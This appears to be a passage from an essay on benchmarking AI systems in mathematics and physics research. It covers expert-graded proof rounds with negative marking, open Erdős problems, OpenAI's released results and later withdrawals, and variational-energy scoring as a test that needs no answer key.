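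The organisers also screened candidate problems on several leading models and chose ten that none of them solved. Another expert had already refereed each human solution to guard against defects. But about a month later, at least one of the four systems in the main test earned a passing grade on seven of the ten.

In October, five systems attempted ten new problems. First Proof introduced negative marks for wrong solutions, so that a system would do better to submit nothing than to submit a bad proof. If a correct proof earns one point and a wrong one loses one, for example, submitting pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Counting a proof as correct if its average mark was at least 0.5, the results were:

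| System | Main models used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), MerLean solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so software built around a model does not always help. Siege left some problems unanswered, and counting only solved problems does not distinguish these from wrong answers.

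Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so this test may be approaching saturation in correctness as well. Referees can still measure other qualities. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for their writing.

Expert grading takes a lot of time. Each of the last two rounds brought together about 30 referees for two days to grade ten problems, and ten problems are too few to separate closely matched systems. Automatic proof graders may eventually reduce the work. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the June referees' reports as a test set for such graders.

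Physicists could adopt the same procedure for derivations. It would be well suited to catching the errors that the best models still make, such as applying a result outside the conditions in which it holds. But physics referees would also have to judge whether an approximation is good enough, and they may disagree about that more often than mathematicians do about a proof.

### Problems that nobody has solved

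Unsolved problems have no answer key that could leak or contain mistakes, and solving one would be valuable in itself. They already work as a test in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem for each system. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other systems solved none.

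Scores near zero are as uninformative for ranking models as scores near 100%. If one model solves two problems and another solves none, a paired comparison gives p = 0.5. The advantage of using a fixed list of problems is that readers know how many were attempted. Companies tend to announce successes and not failures, and nobody can calculate a success rate from the successes alone.

The solve rate also depends heavily on which problems are on the list and how the system works. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 results in October from about 4,000 open problems across mathematics. Full solutions made up 63% of the results, or about 6% of the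 problems attempted, and 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so even a large collection of results needs checking after release.

Open problems in physics seem harder for current agents than those in mathematics. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of a kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than in mathematics and fully solved none of the problems.

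This is a useful warning against reading 90% on a corrected benchmark as 90% of a physicist's ability, but as a measurement it has the weaknesses that Adamczewski and Bloom wanted to avoid. Ansari and colleagues do not name the problems or say how many there were, how much computing the agents used, or what counted as progress. If there were five problems, for instance, solving none would be compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, at which the chance of solving none is 5% (0.55⁵). The problems may also have been harder than the mathematical ones.

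A test would be more informative if its organisers published a fixed list of problems and a budget before any agent started. Specialists would then grade the results without knowing which system produced them. Since full solutions will be rare, the specialists would also need to recognise partial progress, such as solving a special case or proving that a popular approach can't work. Agreeing in advance on what counts as partial progress would make the grades depend less on each specialist's taste.

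Some physics problems, such as finding the lowest energy of a quantum system, can be scored automatically without a known answer. By the variational principle, the energy calculated exactly from any trial state is never below the true minimum, so a lower value is always closer to the true one. For the helium atom, a simple textbook trial state gives −77.5 electronvolts, while the true value is about −79.0. For a large system of interacting electrons, where nobody knows the true value, a tester could still rank agents by the lowest energy they reach and check each result independently.

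Such a test stays informative until the agents get so close to the minimum that further gains no longer matter. But it covers only problems that reduce to a number, which excludes explaining why some materials superconduct at unusually high temperatures. Physicists would have to judge a proposed explanation by its reasoning and by experiments that might take years.
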